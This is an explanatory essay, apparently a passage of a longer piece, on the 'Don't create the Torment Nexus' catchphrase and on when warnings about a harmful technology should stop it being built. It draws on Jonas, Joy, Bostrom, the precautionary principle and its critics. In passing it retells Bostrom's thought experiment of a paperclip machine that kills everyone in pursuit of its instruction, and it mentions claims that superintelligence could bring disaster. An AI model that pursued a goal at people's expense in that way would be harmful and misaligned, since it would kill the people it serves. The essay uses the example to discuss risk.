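# The "Don't Create the Torment Nexus" argument: when warnings about a harmful technology should stop it from being built

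## Where the phrase comes from and what it argues

"Don't create the Torment Nexus" is a catchphrase about technology companies that build what a novel warned against. It began as a joke on Twitter in November 2021. Critics of Silicon Valley have since applied it to virtual worlds, eye-tracking advertisements, a television game show and artificial intelligence. It has also become shorthand for the argument that nobody should build a technology whose harm is clear in advance, whatever else it offers. The argument depends on warnings, which here means any public claims, in fiction or nonfiction, that a technology will do serious harm if somebody builds it.

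### The joke and its spread

Alex Blechman, a staff writer at the satirical newspaper The Onion, posted the joke on 8 November 2021. In it, a science-fiction author says they invented the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale. A technology company then announces, "At long last, we have created the Torment Nexus", and credits the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. To readers at the time, the obvious target was Facebook, which in the previous two weeks had renamed itself Meta and presented its plans for a "metaverse", a shared virtual world in which people would meet, work and play. The word "metaverse" comes from *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson's satirical, dystopian novel of 1992.

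The post collected more than 35,000 retweets and 120,000 likes in seven months, according to Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes. Its entry defines the trope as making a product that fiction had presented as one nobody should ever make, but some of the uses it records are looser. In January 2022, two months after the joke appeared, a Twitter user answered a promotional video about 6G and "mixed reality" by saying how glad he was that so many people were working hard to create the Torment Nexus. He used the phrase to criticize the product without mentioning a novel.

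Other uses still referred to a particular story. In February 2022 MoviePass, a cinema subscription company, said that its new app would give people credit for watching advertisements and would use the phone's camera to pause an advertisement if they looked away. People recognised a scene from the television series *Black Mirror* and replied with Blechman's post. They posted it again that June, when Netflix announced a real competition modelled on its drama *Squid Game*, with 456 players and a prize of $4.56 million.

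In December 2023, the British science-fiction novelist Charles Stross called the joke a "worryingly accurate summary" of Silicon Valley in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying...* His examples include Elon Musk's plan to colonise Mars, Jeff Bezos's preference for giant orbital habitats, Peter Thiel's funding of life extension, and the $10 billion Mark Zuckerberg had by then spent on the metaverse. Stross wrote that these men have mistaken "cautionary tales and entertainments for a road map".

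Stross spends much of the essay, though, on a different complaint. He traces the science fiction of the billionaires' youth back to the magazine editors Hugo Gernsback and John W. Campbell, and finds elitism, racism and frontier colonialism in it. On this account, the trouble lies in what the stories celebrated as much as in what they warned of. The blogger Noah Smith objects to this change of subject in *In defense of science fiction*. Stross also concedes that writers like him are entertainers working to please an audience, and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental". If so, a novel in which an invention ends in disaster is no better evidence about the invention than one in which it ends well.

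In New Scientist in December 2025, the novelist and science journalist Annalee Newitz gave the phrase a narrower meaning, using it for a kind of misreading in which people fix on the futuristic machine in a story and ignore the story's point. They pair this with what they call the Blueprint Problem, the belief that fiction gives an exact model of the future and that copying it will lead somewhere glorious. Their examples of the Torment Nexus are Meta's metaverse and Palantir, Thiel's data-analysis and surveillance company. On an earlier podcast, Marx and Newitz's *Silicon Valley Doesn't Get Science Fiction*, Newitz had discussed how technology leaders use science fiction to justify terrible futures.

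The historian Jill Lepore cites Blechman's post in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026. Her "Artificial State" is the rule of people by machines that corporations make and own. She writes that its architects had more than a century of warnings about a particular set of tools and "decided to build those tools", a line quoted in *Rule by automation*, a review of the book by Szalai (2026). Lepore blames the decline of the humanities for leaving Silicon Valley unable to read. Szalai, a New York Times critic, is not convinced by this diagnosis, and wonders whether Musk, Lepore's main example, "simply doesn't care" and whether better close reading would save anyone.

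*The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) makes a harder charge than bad reading. Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, links to Blechman's post while describing AI companies whose leaders call the technology incredibly dangerous but also insist that they must be the ones to build it, as quickly as possible. Such leaders have understood the warning, or can at least repeat it, but they have a reason for going ahead anyway, and that reason needs a separate answer.

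### Three claims under one phrase

So the same few words can carry quite different accusations, and each of them needs its own evidence.

One accusation is that the builders misread a story, but this has almost no bearing on whether the technology they are building is dangerous. Musk has called *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* the book that influenced him most, while Lepore reads it as an indictment of imperialism and the very rich. If she is right, Musk misread the book, but that doesn't make his rockets any more or less dangerous. People can also understand a story and still build what it describes. Ernest Cline presumably understood his own novel *Ready Player One*, in which people lose themselves in a virtual world. In January 2024 he announced a metaverse platform, which Lucas Ropek of Gizmodo called Cline's own Torment Nexus.

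It can also be unclear what a story warns against. A commenter on the Know Your Meme entry protests that even *Terminator* only portrays giving an AI control of nuclear weapons as stupid, not building AI. Interviewed in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, Lepore borrows the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's view that the whole robot-apocalypse genre is really about the modern corporation, which already pursues one goal without remorse. A reader who accepts this view will want to restrain companies rather than the robots that a literal reading warns against.

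A different accusation is that the technology's purpose is to do harm. This is true of the Torment Nexus, and the joke depends on it. Blechman never describes the machine, because readers can learn all there is to know from its name. It has no users or benefits, and nobody disagrees about what it does. Real technologies are almost never like this, so calling one a Torment Nexus assumes the harmful purpose that its critics have to show.

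The remaining accusation is a forecast that the technology will probably do great harm, whatever its purpose. This accusation matters most for AI, because its developers intend it to be useful. A novel can suggest what to investigate, but only evidence about how the technology works and what people will do with it can support the forecast.

### Design, misuse and accident

Forecasts of harm differ in how the harm is supposed to come about.

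Harm by design is harm that a technology does when it works as its makers intend. The Torment Nexus is the pure case, and MoviePass's eye-tracking is a mild one, since the feature's purpose was to check on the viewer.

Harm by misuse happens when someone uses a technology for a purpose its makers did not intend. Palantir is an odd example here because its name fits misuse better than design. The palantíri in *The Lord of the Rings* are seeing-stones made for communicating across great distances, and they become dangerous after Sauron, the enemy, gets hold of one.

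Accidental harm requires no ill will. The best-known illustration is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Lepore retells in the interview. Someone instructs a machine to make as many paper clips as it can, as cheaply and quickly as possible. The machine ends up killing everyone, because people get in the way and their bodies contain minerals it could use. This happens because the instruction left out everything else people care about. Like Chiang, Lepore doubts that real machines would behave this way unless the people who run ruthless corporations programmed them to, in which case the harm would be partly by design.

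Lepore's own history of the Artificial State describes a slower accident. In Szalai's account, it starts with a "perfectly sensible" wish to make government run smoothly, first through census counts and then through identification numbers. The Indian Express's *The sci-fi fantasy behind the Artificial State* summarises Lepore's view as being that people built the Artificial State by accident and built it badly.

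These differences matter because they determine what people can do besides not building the technology. If the harm is by design, there is no other option, because removing the harm would remove the product. People can try to prevent misuse by controlling who gets the technology. After an accident, they can try to find and fix the fault, provided that someone survives to do it. The differences also affect how much anyone can know beforehand. The Torment Nexus argument is about plain harm, which people can see before building because it follows from what the technology is for or how it works. Harm by design is nearly always plain, but misuse and accidents are plain only when the mechanism is understood well enough that the bad outcome is more than one possibility among many.

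### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The harm from the technology is plain in advance.
2. The harm outweighs the benefit.
3. The builder could refrain from building it.
4. Refraining would prevent or reduce the harm.
5. So the builder should refrain.

The conclusion also depends on the moral principle that people should not do something that causes more harm than good when holding back would reduce the harm. Hardly anyone disputes this principle. The disagreements are about the numbered premises.

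Harm can be "plain" in the sense of premise 1 without being certain. A one-in-ten chance of losing a hundred times what the technology is worth is a bad bet on average, and someone can see that without knowing how it will turn out. Premise 1 does exclude harm that is merely imaginable, since an ingenious critic can imagine harm from anything.

The slogan leaves out premise 2, and so does the strictest form of the argument, which holds that harm of this kind rules out a technology whatever its benefits. That is easy to accept for a machine that produces only torment, but much harder for a technology that might also cure diseases. In the harder case, anyone making the argument has to weigh benefits against harms openly, and estimate both before either exists.

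Premise 3 is about whether the builder is free not to build. A company can usually drop a product, and an engineer inside it can refuse the work but will face consequences. A government that believes a rival is building the same weapon may say it has no choice, but it often means that holding back would have serious consequences.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because the joke has only one company in it. If five others are building the same machine, one company's refusal may delay the harm by only a month. The leaders Finn describes rely on this when they say that the technology is dangerous and that they should be the ones to build it. They concede the harm but deny that their own restraint would do much to prevent it. Restraint here means deciding not to build something they could build and have reason to build.

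### The metaverse as a test

The metaverse is the case that the joke was about, and it makes a poor Torment Nexus.

Premise 1 fails because the dangers in *Snow Crash* don't follow from what Meta's headsets and software are for, or from how they work. Those dangers include a drug that is also a computer virus and can wreck a programmer's mind through what he sees in the virtual world, and an America that has largely broken up into private franchises. The more likely harms of a virtual world owned by an advertising company are more ordinary, perhaps closer tracking of what people look at and more hours lost to a screen. These harms deserve regulators' attention, but they were already familiar from social media, and people can avoid what headsets add by not wearing them.

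Without a clear and serious harm, there is little to weigh under premise 2. The $10 billion loss that Stross reports fell on Meta, which chose to spend the money. Premise 3 clearly holds, because nobody was forcing Zuckerberg. The case for premise 4 is mixed. Other people, including Cline, wanted to build such worlds, but few had as much money to put into one, so a refusal by Meta would probably have slowed development overall. However, nobody had shown that these worlds were very harmful.

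The remaining charge is misreading, and even that rests largely on Zuckerberg's borrowing of the word "metaverse" from Stephenson. He may have missed Stephenson's satire, but he may just as well have noticed it and liked the technology anyway. The *Squid Game* competition is similar. Netflix crassly turned a drama about desperate people dying for money into a game show in which nobody dies.

### False alarms and ignored alarms

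A false alarm is a warning against a technology that proved harmless or clearly beneficial. An ignored alarm is a correct warning that nobody acted on in time. Warnings about the metaverse look closer to false alarms, but harmlessness is evidence against a warning only when a great many people have used the technology.

In Blechman's joke, a company ignores a novelist's warning and builds a machine that torments people. The joke wouldn't work if the machine had turned out fine, or if the company had read the novel and dropped the project. People who collect examples of the Torment Nexus therefore miss both false alarms and warnings that were heeded. Successful warnings are especially easy to miss because the harm they prevent never arrives, so they can later look exactly like false alarms.

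Whether the argument should stop anyone from building a technology depends on the rest of that record, and opinion falls into roughly three groups. Some hold that all four premises are true of certain technologies, and that nobody should build those. Others think such warnings are overused, because critics call harms obvious when they are only imaginable, and nobody counts the benefits that society gives up. A third group accepts the danger but doubts that refusing to build would help, because somebody else will build the technology anyway. They disagree about how often past warnings were right, whether restraint has lasted where people tried it, and how much of either history applies to AI.

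## The case for not building what is plainly dangerous

People who think all four premises hold for some technologies usually argue from philosophy and risk analysis going back to the 1970s, rather than from novels. Their central claim is that some losses are so large and final that ordinary benefits can't justify risking them. The classic statement of this claim is *The Imperative of Responsibility* by the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984.

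### Jonas on bad forecasts

Jonas thought that older moral theories had become too limited for what people could now do. His earlier essay *Technology and Responsibility* observes that they all treated the human condition as fixed and human action as narrow in range. Someone who lied or stole harmed a person nearby, and soon. Modern technology has effects across the planet and over centuries, and people's ability to cause these effects has outgrown their ability to predict them. Berdinesen (2023), in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, summarises the thesis of Jonas's book as the claim that the golden promises of technology have turned into a threat that is now inseparable from it.

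Jonas concludes that people have a duty to act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes a stricter version, that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". It follows that when everything is at stake and nobody can tell whether the hopeful or the frightening forecast is right, people should act on the frightening one.

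Jonas has three reasons for this. Evolution proceeds by small changes, so most of its mistakes are small, whereas technology takes large steps quickly and may leave no time to correct an error. People also come to depend on what they have built, so they are much less free to choose later steps than the first. Finally, every later improvement depends on humanity's survival, so no improvement could make up for losing it. Jonas does allow a leader to risk everything to save a people from destruction, but not to make life richer or easier, which is all that most new technologies promise.

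If the loss would be a hundred times the benefit, heeding a warning is the better bet whenever it has more than a one-in-100 chance of being right. Anyone who follows this rule will heed many false alarms, but the rule is still sensible. Jonas expected people to mock the alarmists afterwards and thought this unjust, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". This defence applies to warnings that people acted on, but not to those that everyone ignored and that no disaster followed.

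Jonas also calls for a "heuristics of fear", which means imagining the distant results of a technology vividly enough to be moved by them. This is useful for noticing dangers but not for ranking them, since people can vividly imagine things that will never happen. His rule also sets no minimum probability. He would treat a doubtful but possible total loss as certain, which could rule out almost anything. The word "essence" causes more trouble. Jonas says that if future people had lost their dignity and didn't mind, their lack of protest would be "the gravest accusation". Someone who thinks that people very different from us might still live well has no reason to agree. His argument is much more persuasive about human survival and about dangers with a known mechanism.

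### Joy's call for relinquishment

In April 2000, Wired published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. It warned against genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms. In *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, the 1999 talk that he expanded into the essay, Joy contrasted these fields with the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons of the twentieth century, which often required large plants, such as those for processing uranium, or knowledge and facilities that few people had. He expected the new technologies to be small and portable enough for small groups to use. The essay adds that some of them could copy themselves, so a microbe or machine could keep spreading after a single release, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

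Joy cited fiction, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* and the film *Twelve Monkeys*. But he also cited nonfiction in which supporters of the technologies described the same dangers, so his case doesn't depend on fiction.

Joy's most controversial proposal was relinquishment. Dixon described it in *Manifest Technology*, a report from the time, as the possibility of voluntarily giving up scientific investigation and technological progress in these areas. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Communications of the ACM* that the dangers were real but that Joy wanted to give up far too much. He argued that abandoning whole fields would mean cancelling cancer treatments and would push the research underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise.

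Kurzweil nevertheless accepted relinquishment "at the right level". He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which researchers would agree not to develop physical entities that can replicate in a natural environment. He also supported a ban on self-replicating entities that carry their own copying instructions. Replicators would instead have to get the instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. So Joy's leading critic agreed that nobody should build certain things, but disagreed about how broadly to define them, and on this his argument was stronger. A machine that can reproduce in the wild is dangerous because of how it works, while many nanotechnology projects involve no such machine.

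Kurzweil was less convincing when he took comfort from people's fairly good record of containing computer viruses. He granted that these viruses don't usually kill anyone, and expected a far more serious response to something that did. But people learned to contain computer viruses by living through many outbreaks, and they might not survive one outbreak of a replicator that was lethal enough.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could make the choices Joy wanted. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him asking whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. If people can't answer that after more than 50 years, he argues, they can't decide in advance which technologies to forgo. His argument is strong for technologies like cars, whose large benefits and harms are spread over many people. It is much weaker where the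 worst outcome is mass death, because nobody needs a full account of benefits and harms to see that a laboratory shouldn't release a lethal pathogen.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accused Joy of the "tunnel vision" common in technological prophecy, which makes threats seem larger and solutions smaller because it ignores how society responds. This omission matters most for forecasts of misuse, which depend on what people do as well as what a device can do, and less if the harm would be over before society could respond.

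### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes how a civilisation could destroy itself by invention without being unusually reckless. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. If it did, it couldn't put the ball back, since "we can invent but we cannot un-invent".

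Bostrom's main illustration begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could have tried to keep the method secret, but other physicists would have discovered it, and soon any capable student could have. Among the millions of people able to destroy a city, a few would have done it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. A ban on glass or batteries would have come too late to save many cities.

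Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, the world can't reliably solve its shared problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

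Easy nuclear weapons are a case of misuse. Bostrom also describes military technology that rewards whichever state strikes first, and products like fossil fuels that do slight damage with each use but enormous damage when billions of people use them. His last category is unforeseen accidents. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. In 1942 their predecessors had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion couldn't ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks people were lucky that the mistake was in the later calculation. A tiny calculated risk is reassuring only if the calculation is very unlikely to be wrong.

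In its simplest form, though, the urn is a poor argument against building any particular thing. If nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it, the harm is never plain in advance, and the only way to avoid a black ball is to stop inventing altogether. Bostrom rejects that as unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He therefore gives the balls textures, which offer some clue to their colours, and argues that people should avoid particularly perilous lines of work, such as bioweapons and laser isotope separation. The latter could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs while making nuclear energy only slightly cheaper. More generally, he favours differential development, or slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones.

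If people draw a black ball anyway, the remaining defences are grim. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing cameras and microphones, with software to detect suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He mostly leaves the arguments against such a system to others, but its unpleasantness is one of the better reasons not to invent a weapon that would make people want it.

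The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). Kurzweil's narrow bans suggest that "never" is too strong. Still, nuclear reactors and bombs rely on the same physics, so anyone who gives up one may have to give up part of the other.

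Nielsen, a physicist and writer, considers "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. People might be able to defend against some of them, for example by becoming immune to a pathogen before anyone releases it. He calls a recipe "dominant" if it would be extremely difficult to defend against in any circumstances. The likely protection then is to suppress the research that leads to it. The case for not building is about as strong here as it gets, because waiting for better defences wouldn't help. But Nielsen also points out that anyone who didn't know the physics would have found it absurd that bringing together two lumps of inert material, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city, as the Hiroshima bomb did. The danger became plain only to people who already understood most of what they needed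 to build the bomb.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Governments have tried to turn some of this reasoning into policy through the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protective action. The weak form, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. GDRC's *The Rio Declaration* identifies anticipation as the principle's central element.

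Principle 15 removes only one excuse for doing nothing. A government can admit that a technology might be dangerous, decide that a ban would cost too much, and allow the technology without breaking the rule. The principle also doesn't specify how much evidence of a threat is required.

The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmental campaigners agreed at a meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998. It says that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if scientists haven't fully established some of the causes and effects. It puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponents and, unlike the weaker form, doesn't require the harm to be serious or irreversible or the precautions to be cost-effective. It also calls for an open and democratic decision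 that considers all the alternatives, including not going ahead.

When nobody knows whether a product is harmful, regulators may act under Rio but should act under Wingspread. Under Wingspread, a developer who can't show that a product is safe may also be unable to sell it. Since nobody can prove that anything is completely safe, the effect of this rule depends heavily on how much proof regulators ask for.

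The Torment Nexus argument falls between the two. It concludes that the technology should not be built, which Rio doesn't require. But under premise 1, the critic must first show how the harm would come about. Only then is it reasonable to ask the developer why the mechanism wouldn't operate or how anyone would contain it.

### When waiting is better

Neither form of the principle includes a rule for how long to hold off. The argument from irreversibility offers better guidance on this. People who wait can usually build the technology later, but they may not be able to undo it once it is built. If waiting also brings new knowledge, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, as the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

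A simple formula captures most of the trade-off. Suppose a technology would bring a benefit B each year, and building it now carries a probability p of an irreversible loss L. If people wait d years and use the time to make it safer, the probability falls to p′. They give up dB in benefits and reduce the expected loss by (p − p′)L. So waiting is better when

(p − p′)L > dB

Suppose ten years of work would cut the risk from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. Waiting would mean giving up 10 years of the technology's benefits. If the loss would be worth 1,000 years of those benefits, waiting saves 0.03 × 1,000, or 30 years' worth, so people should wait. If the loss would be worth only 200 years of benefits, waiting saves 6 years' worth, so they should build now. The two sides balance when the loss is worth about 333 years of benefits.

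Bostrom imagines a similar choice, in which the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would burn off the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth, and settling the question would take another ten years. By the formula, waiting is better if the loss exceeds 1,000 years of the bomb's benefits, and the end of all life surely does. The formula fits a single decision-maker, though, and the project's leaders had a rival. Bostrom supposes that they would have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't stop for a 1 per cent risk, and might have tested the bomb anyway.

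Even for a single decision-maker, the result depends heavily on guesses. If the ten years of work reduced the risk only to 4 per cent, the saving in the first example would fall from 30 to 10, and waiting would be no better than building immediately. If nobody did safety work, p′ would equal p and there would be no reason to wait. For the same reason, the formula supports delay but not a permanent ban. To justify never building something, a critic has to show that the risk would stay high and that the expected loss exceeds all the benefits the technology would ever bring.

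The formula also has no term for time preference. Economists commonly discount future costs and benefits, and at 3 per cent a year, 1,000 years of steady benefits are worth only about as much today as 33 years of undiscounted benefits. The saving in the first example then shrinks from 30 to about 1, while the cost of waiting falls only from 10 to about 8.5, so the answer becomes "build". Jonas would have objected strongly, because discounting gives very little weight to the lives of people in the distant future. Whether he is right is an ethical question, and it can affect the result more than the estimates of risk do.

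Finally, a single figure for yearly benefit doesn't show who misses out. If the technology would have cured a disease, patients who die during the ten years can't benefit later, so their loss is also irreversible.

### Ruin

Under the waiting formula, a large enough benefit can justify risking any finite loss. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), the former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three colleagues reject this for what they call ruin, a loss so complete that nobody can recover from it. Even with excellent odds, a gambler who keeps playing will eventually go bankrupt if each round carries some chance of losing everything. With a 1 per cent chance of ruin per round, the chance of lasting 100 rounds is about 37 per cent, and of lasting 500, below 1 per cent.

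Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. They think ordinary risk management is enough for harm that stays local, which in their view includes harm from nuclear power used on a limited scale. They do apply the principle to genetically modified crops. They argue that a hidden flaw in these crops could do harm everywhere at once, because modified plants can spread through connected ecosystems and a few varieties may come to dominate the world's food supply.

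The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that these crops carry a risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues point to the crops' global reach and how little people know, but they don't explain how a modified gene would be likely to cause worldwide collapse. Much the same argument could be made against conventional breeding. Breeders have used radiation and chemicals to produce random mutations, and farmers have planted a few conventionally bred wheats over huge areas. Taleb and colleagues reply that traditional breeding is gradual and tested locally, but this describes older farming better than modern seed production. The US National Academies (2016), in *Genetically Engineered Crops*, found no substantiated evidence that the modified foods then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. That doesn't rule out a rare disaster, but years of harmless use should make one seem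 less likely.

The gambler's arithmetic also assumes that the risk per round doesn't fall towards zero. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each round, the total stays below 2 per cent however many rounds there are. People who learn to reduce the risk fast enough can therefore keep inventing without making ruin certain. Even so, nobody should judge a ruinous gamble as if it were the only one. To use this argument against a particular technology, a critic still has to show that the technology is such a gamble.

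### Sunstein's objection and the replies

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. If regulators hold back a new medicine until its makers prove it safe, they protect some patients from side effects but leave others to die of the disease. If a country rejects nuclear power, it may burn more coal. Each choice raises a threat of harm, so a rule against threats of harm gives no guidance.

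Sunstein also explains why people don't notice. They concentrate on dangers that come easily to mind, fear losses more than they value equal gains, and tend to assume that nature is benign. The principle appears to give an answer because they have considered only some of the risks. This objection is a serious problem for the Wingspread version, which applies to almost any threat to health or the environment, but not for Rio, which never required a ban. The simplest version of the objection doesn't apply to the Torment Nexus argument unless someone drops premise 2, which requires a comparison with the benefits.

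Defenders of precaution have mostly replied by narrowing it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule that people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he considers this caution reasonable when the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and can't accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined threats.

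The original Torment Nexus meets these conditions, since nobody wants anything it offers. But a real technology can easily fail the condition about gains. People with a fatal illness, for example, care a great deal about a possible cure, so they have good reason to accept risks that a healthy person would refuse.

Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, answers Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He says precautions should be proportional, which involves two tests. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also count against it. It is efficient if it costs no more than other consistent precautions that would do the job. Suppose the rule is to act against any catastrophe for which there is a scientifically plausible mechanism. Steel argues that this rule supports cutting greenhouse gas emissions, because warming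 could plausibly lead to catastrophe and there is no comparable mechanism by which something like a carbon tax would. Since the rule doesn't also forbid the tax, it avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes.

Under Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, regulators should avoid the worst outcome when they face potentially catastrophic risks and can't assign probabilities to them, provided that they also consider the precautions' costs and the new risks they create. This is close to Gardiner's position, although Sunstein is supposed to be on the other side of the debate.

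These replies refute the claim that precaution must forbid everything. They leave a narrower principle, which applies to realistic catastrophes when the precaution carries no comparable danger. Kurzweil's replicators are a good example, because researchers can give up machines that reproduce in the wild without giving up medicine, and going without such machines would not cause a catastrophe.

The principle is much less help when either choice could lead to catastrophe. Suppose the scientists who fear that their bomb might burn off the atmosphere can't put a number on the risk. Steel's rule counts against testing the bomb, and if "catastrophe" includes a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons as well as the end of humanity, it counts against waiting too. The scientists would have to choose a definition before they could apply the rule, and that choice would largely settle what to do. They couldn't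 compare probabilities instead, as the waiting formula requires, because they don't have any.

The case for not building a technology is strongest when it has a realistic route to irreversible disaster and refusing to build it doesn't invite a disaster of similar size. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, is such a technology. People who would build it anyway may dispute that the route to disaster is realistic, or they may say that refusing is also dangerous. Jonas's exception for averting destruction leaves room for the second answer, but the builders would have to show that the technology is needed to prevent a disaster, not just that it promises a better life.

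## The case that such warnings are overused

People who think critics overuse these warnings usually accept that a technology can do great harm. They object that critics rely on frightening stories or strong feelings instead of evidence, and that nobody counts what people lose by heeding the warnings. They dispute premises 1 and 2, that the harm is plain and that it outweighs the benefit.

### Smith and Andreessen

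Noah Smith makes the moderate version of this case in *In defense of science fiction*, which answers both Stross and Tyler Austin Harper, a scholar who thinks most of the technologies science fiction has inspired are bad. Smith points out that hardly anything on Stross's list is dystopian in the fiction. Novelists tend to treat the settlement of space as a sign that a civilisation has succeeded, as in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy. They give longer lives and virtual worlds some drawbacks, such as overpopulation and boredom, but generally present both as good. The one exception Smith finds is seasteading, or building settlements at sea, which Stephenson mocks in *Snow Crash*.

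That is a good answer to the charge of misreading, but it doesn't show that any of these technologies is safe. On AI, Smith contrasts R2-D2 and WALL-E with the Terminator and says that developers want to build the friendly kind. No doubt they do, but a likeable robot in a film is not evidence that developers will succeed.

Smith's other points don't depend on fiction. He argues that because hardly anyone can predict a new technology's effects on people in the distant future, each one is a bit of a gamble, and people who won't accept this would have to refuse all new technology. He adds that the gambles have mostly turned out well, since technology has lifted people out of desperate poverty and made them healthier. He does concede that the overall effect of the internet and mobile phones is ambiguous, and says that if there is a modern Torment Nexus, it is the phones and social media that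 hold people's attention all day. He also grants that future technologies might turn out worse than past ones, and that people need to manage the risks of AI.

However, some of these gambles are much more predictable than others. It is easy to foresee what a lethal airborne virus would do if it escaped, whereas nobody in 2007 could have known how smartphones would affect friendship. Smith also suggests that nuclear weapons may have prevented more deaths than they caused, because deaths in war fell so much after 1945. He admits that a nuclear war could undo this in an instant, but the trend is even less reassuring than that, because it doesn't show that the risk of such a war was low. As with Taleb's gambler, even with a risk of 1 per cent a year, there would have been a 45 per cent chance of getting through 80 years.

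The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) takes a much harder line in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He sees *Frankenstein*, Oppenheimer and *Terminator* as updated forms of the Prometheus myth, and "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" as names for a 60-year campaign to demoralise society. He says the precautionary principle would have prevented virtually all progress since people first used fire. He believes any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and calls those deaths a form of murder. Yet he also makes a Torment Nexus accusation himself, against people who he says are using Orwell's *1984* as "an instruction manual" for controlling speech.

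Andreessen's best point is that nobody sees the people harmed when a useful technology isn't built. A patient who dies because nobody developed a drug will never know that it could have saved them, and neither will their family. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. If so, a company that drops a useful product deprives other people of far more value than it loses itself. But products can also harm strangers, and Nordhaus was estimating profits, not that harm. If it is murder to delay a machine that would save lives, it is also murder to rush out one that kills people. Choosing between delay and release therefore requires an estimate of the deaths each would cause, which Andreessen doesn't attempt.

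Andreessen also claims that people invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German policy on air pollution in the early 1970s. His claim that giving up on nuclear power was a mistake is stronger, because coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity. However, people discovered this by comparing risks, which is a large part of the risk management he wants to abandon. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) replies less convincingly, citing the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as an example of growth without risk management or ethics. Bankman-Fried took his customers' money, and we can learn little from that about whether any technology is dangerous.

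### Why fiction is weak evidence

Storytellers need something to go wrong. A novel in which a new medicine works and everyone feels better would have no plot, so even a writer who favors the medicine has to add a side effect, a shortage or a villain. The writer needs one of these whether the real medicine would be good or bad, so the medicine's failure in a novel is weak evidence about the real one's effects.

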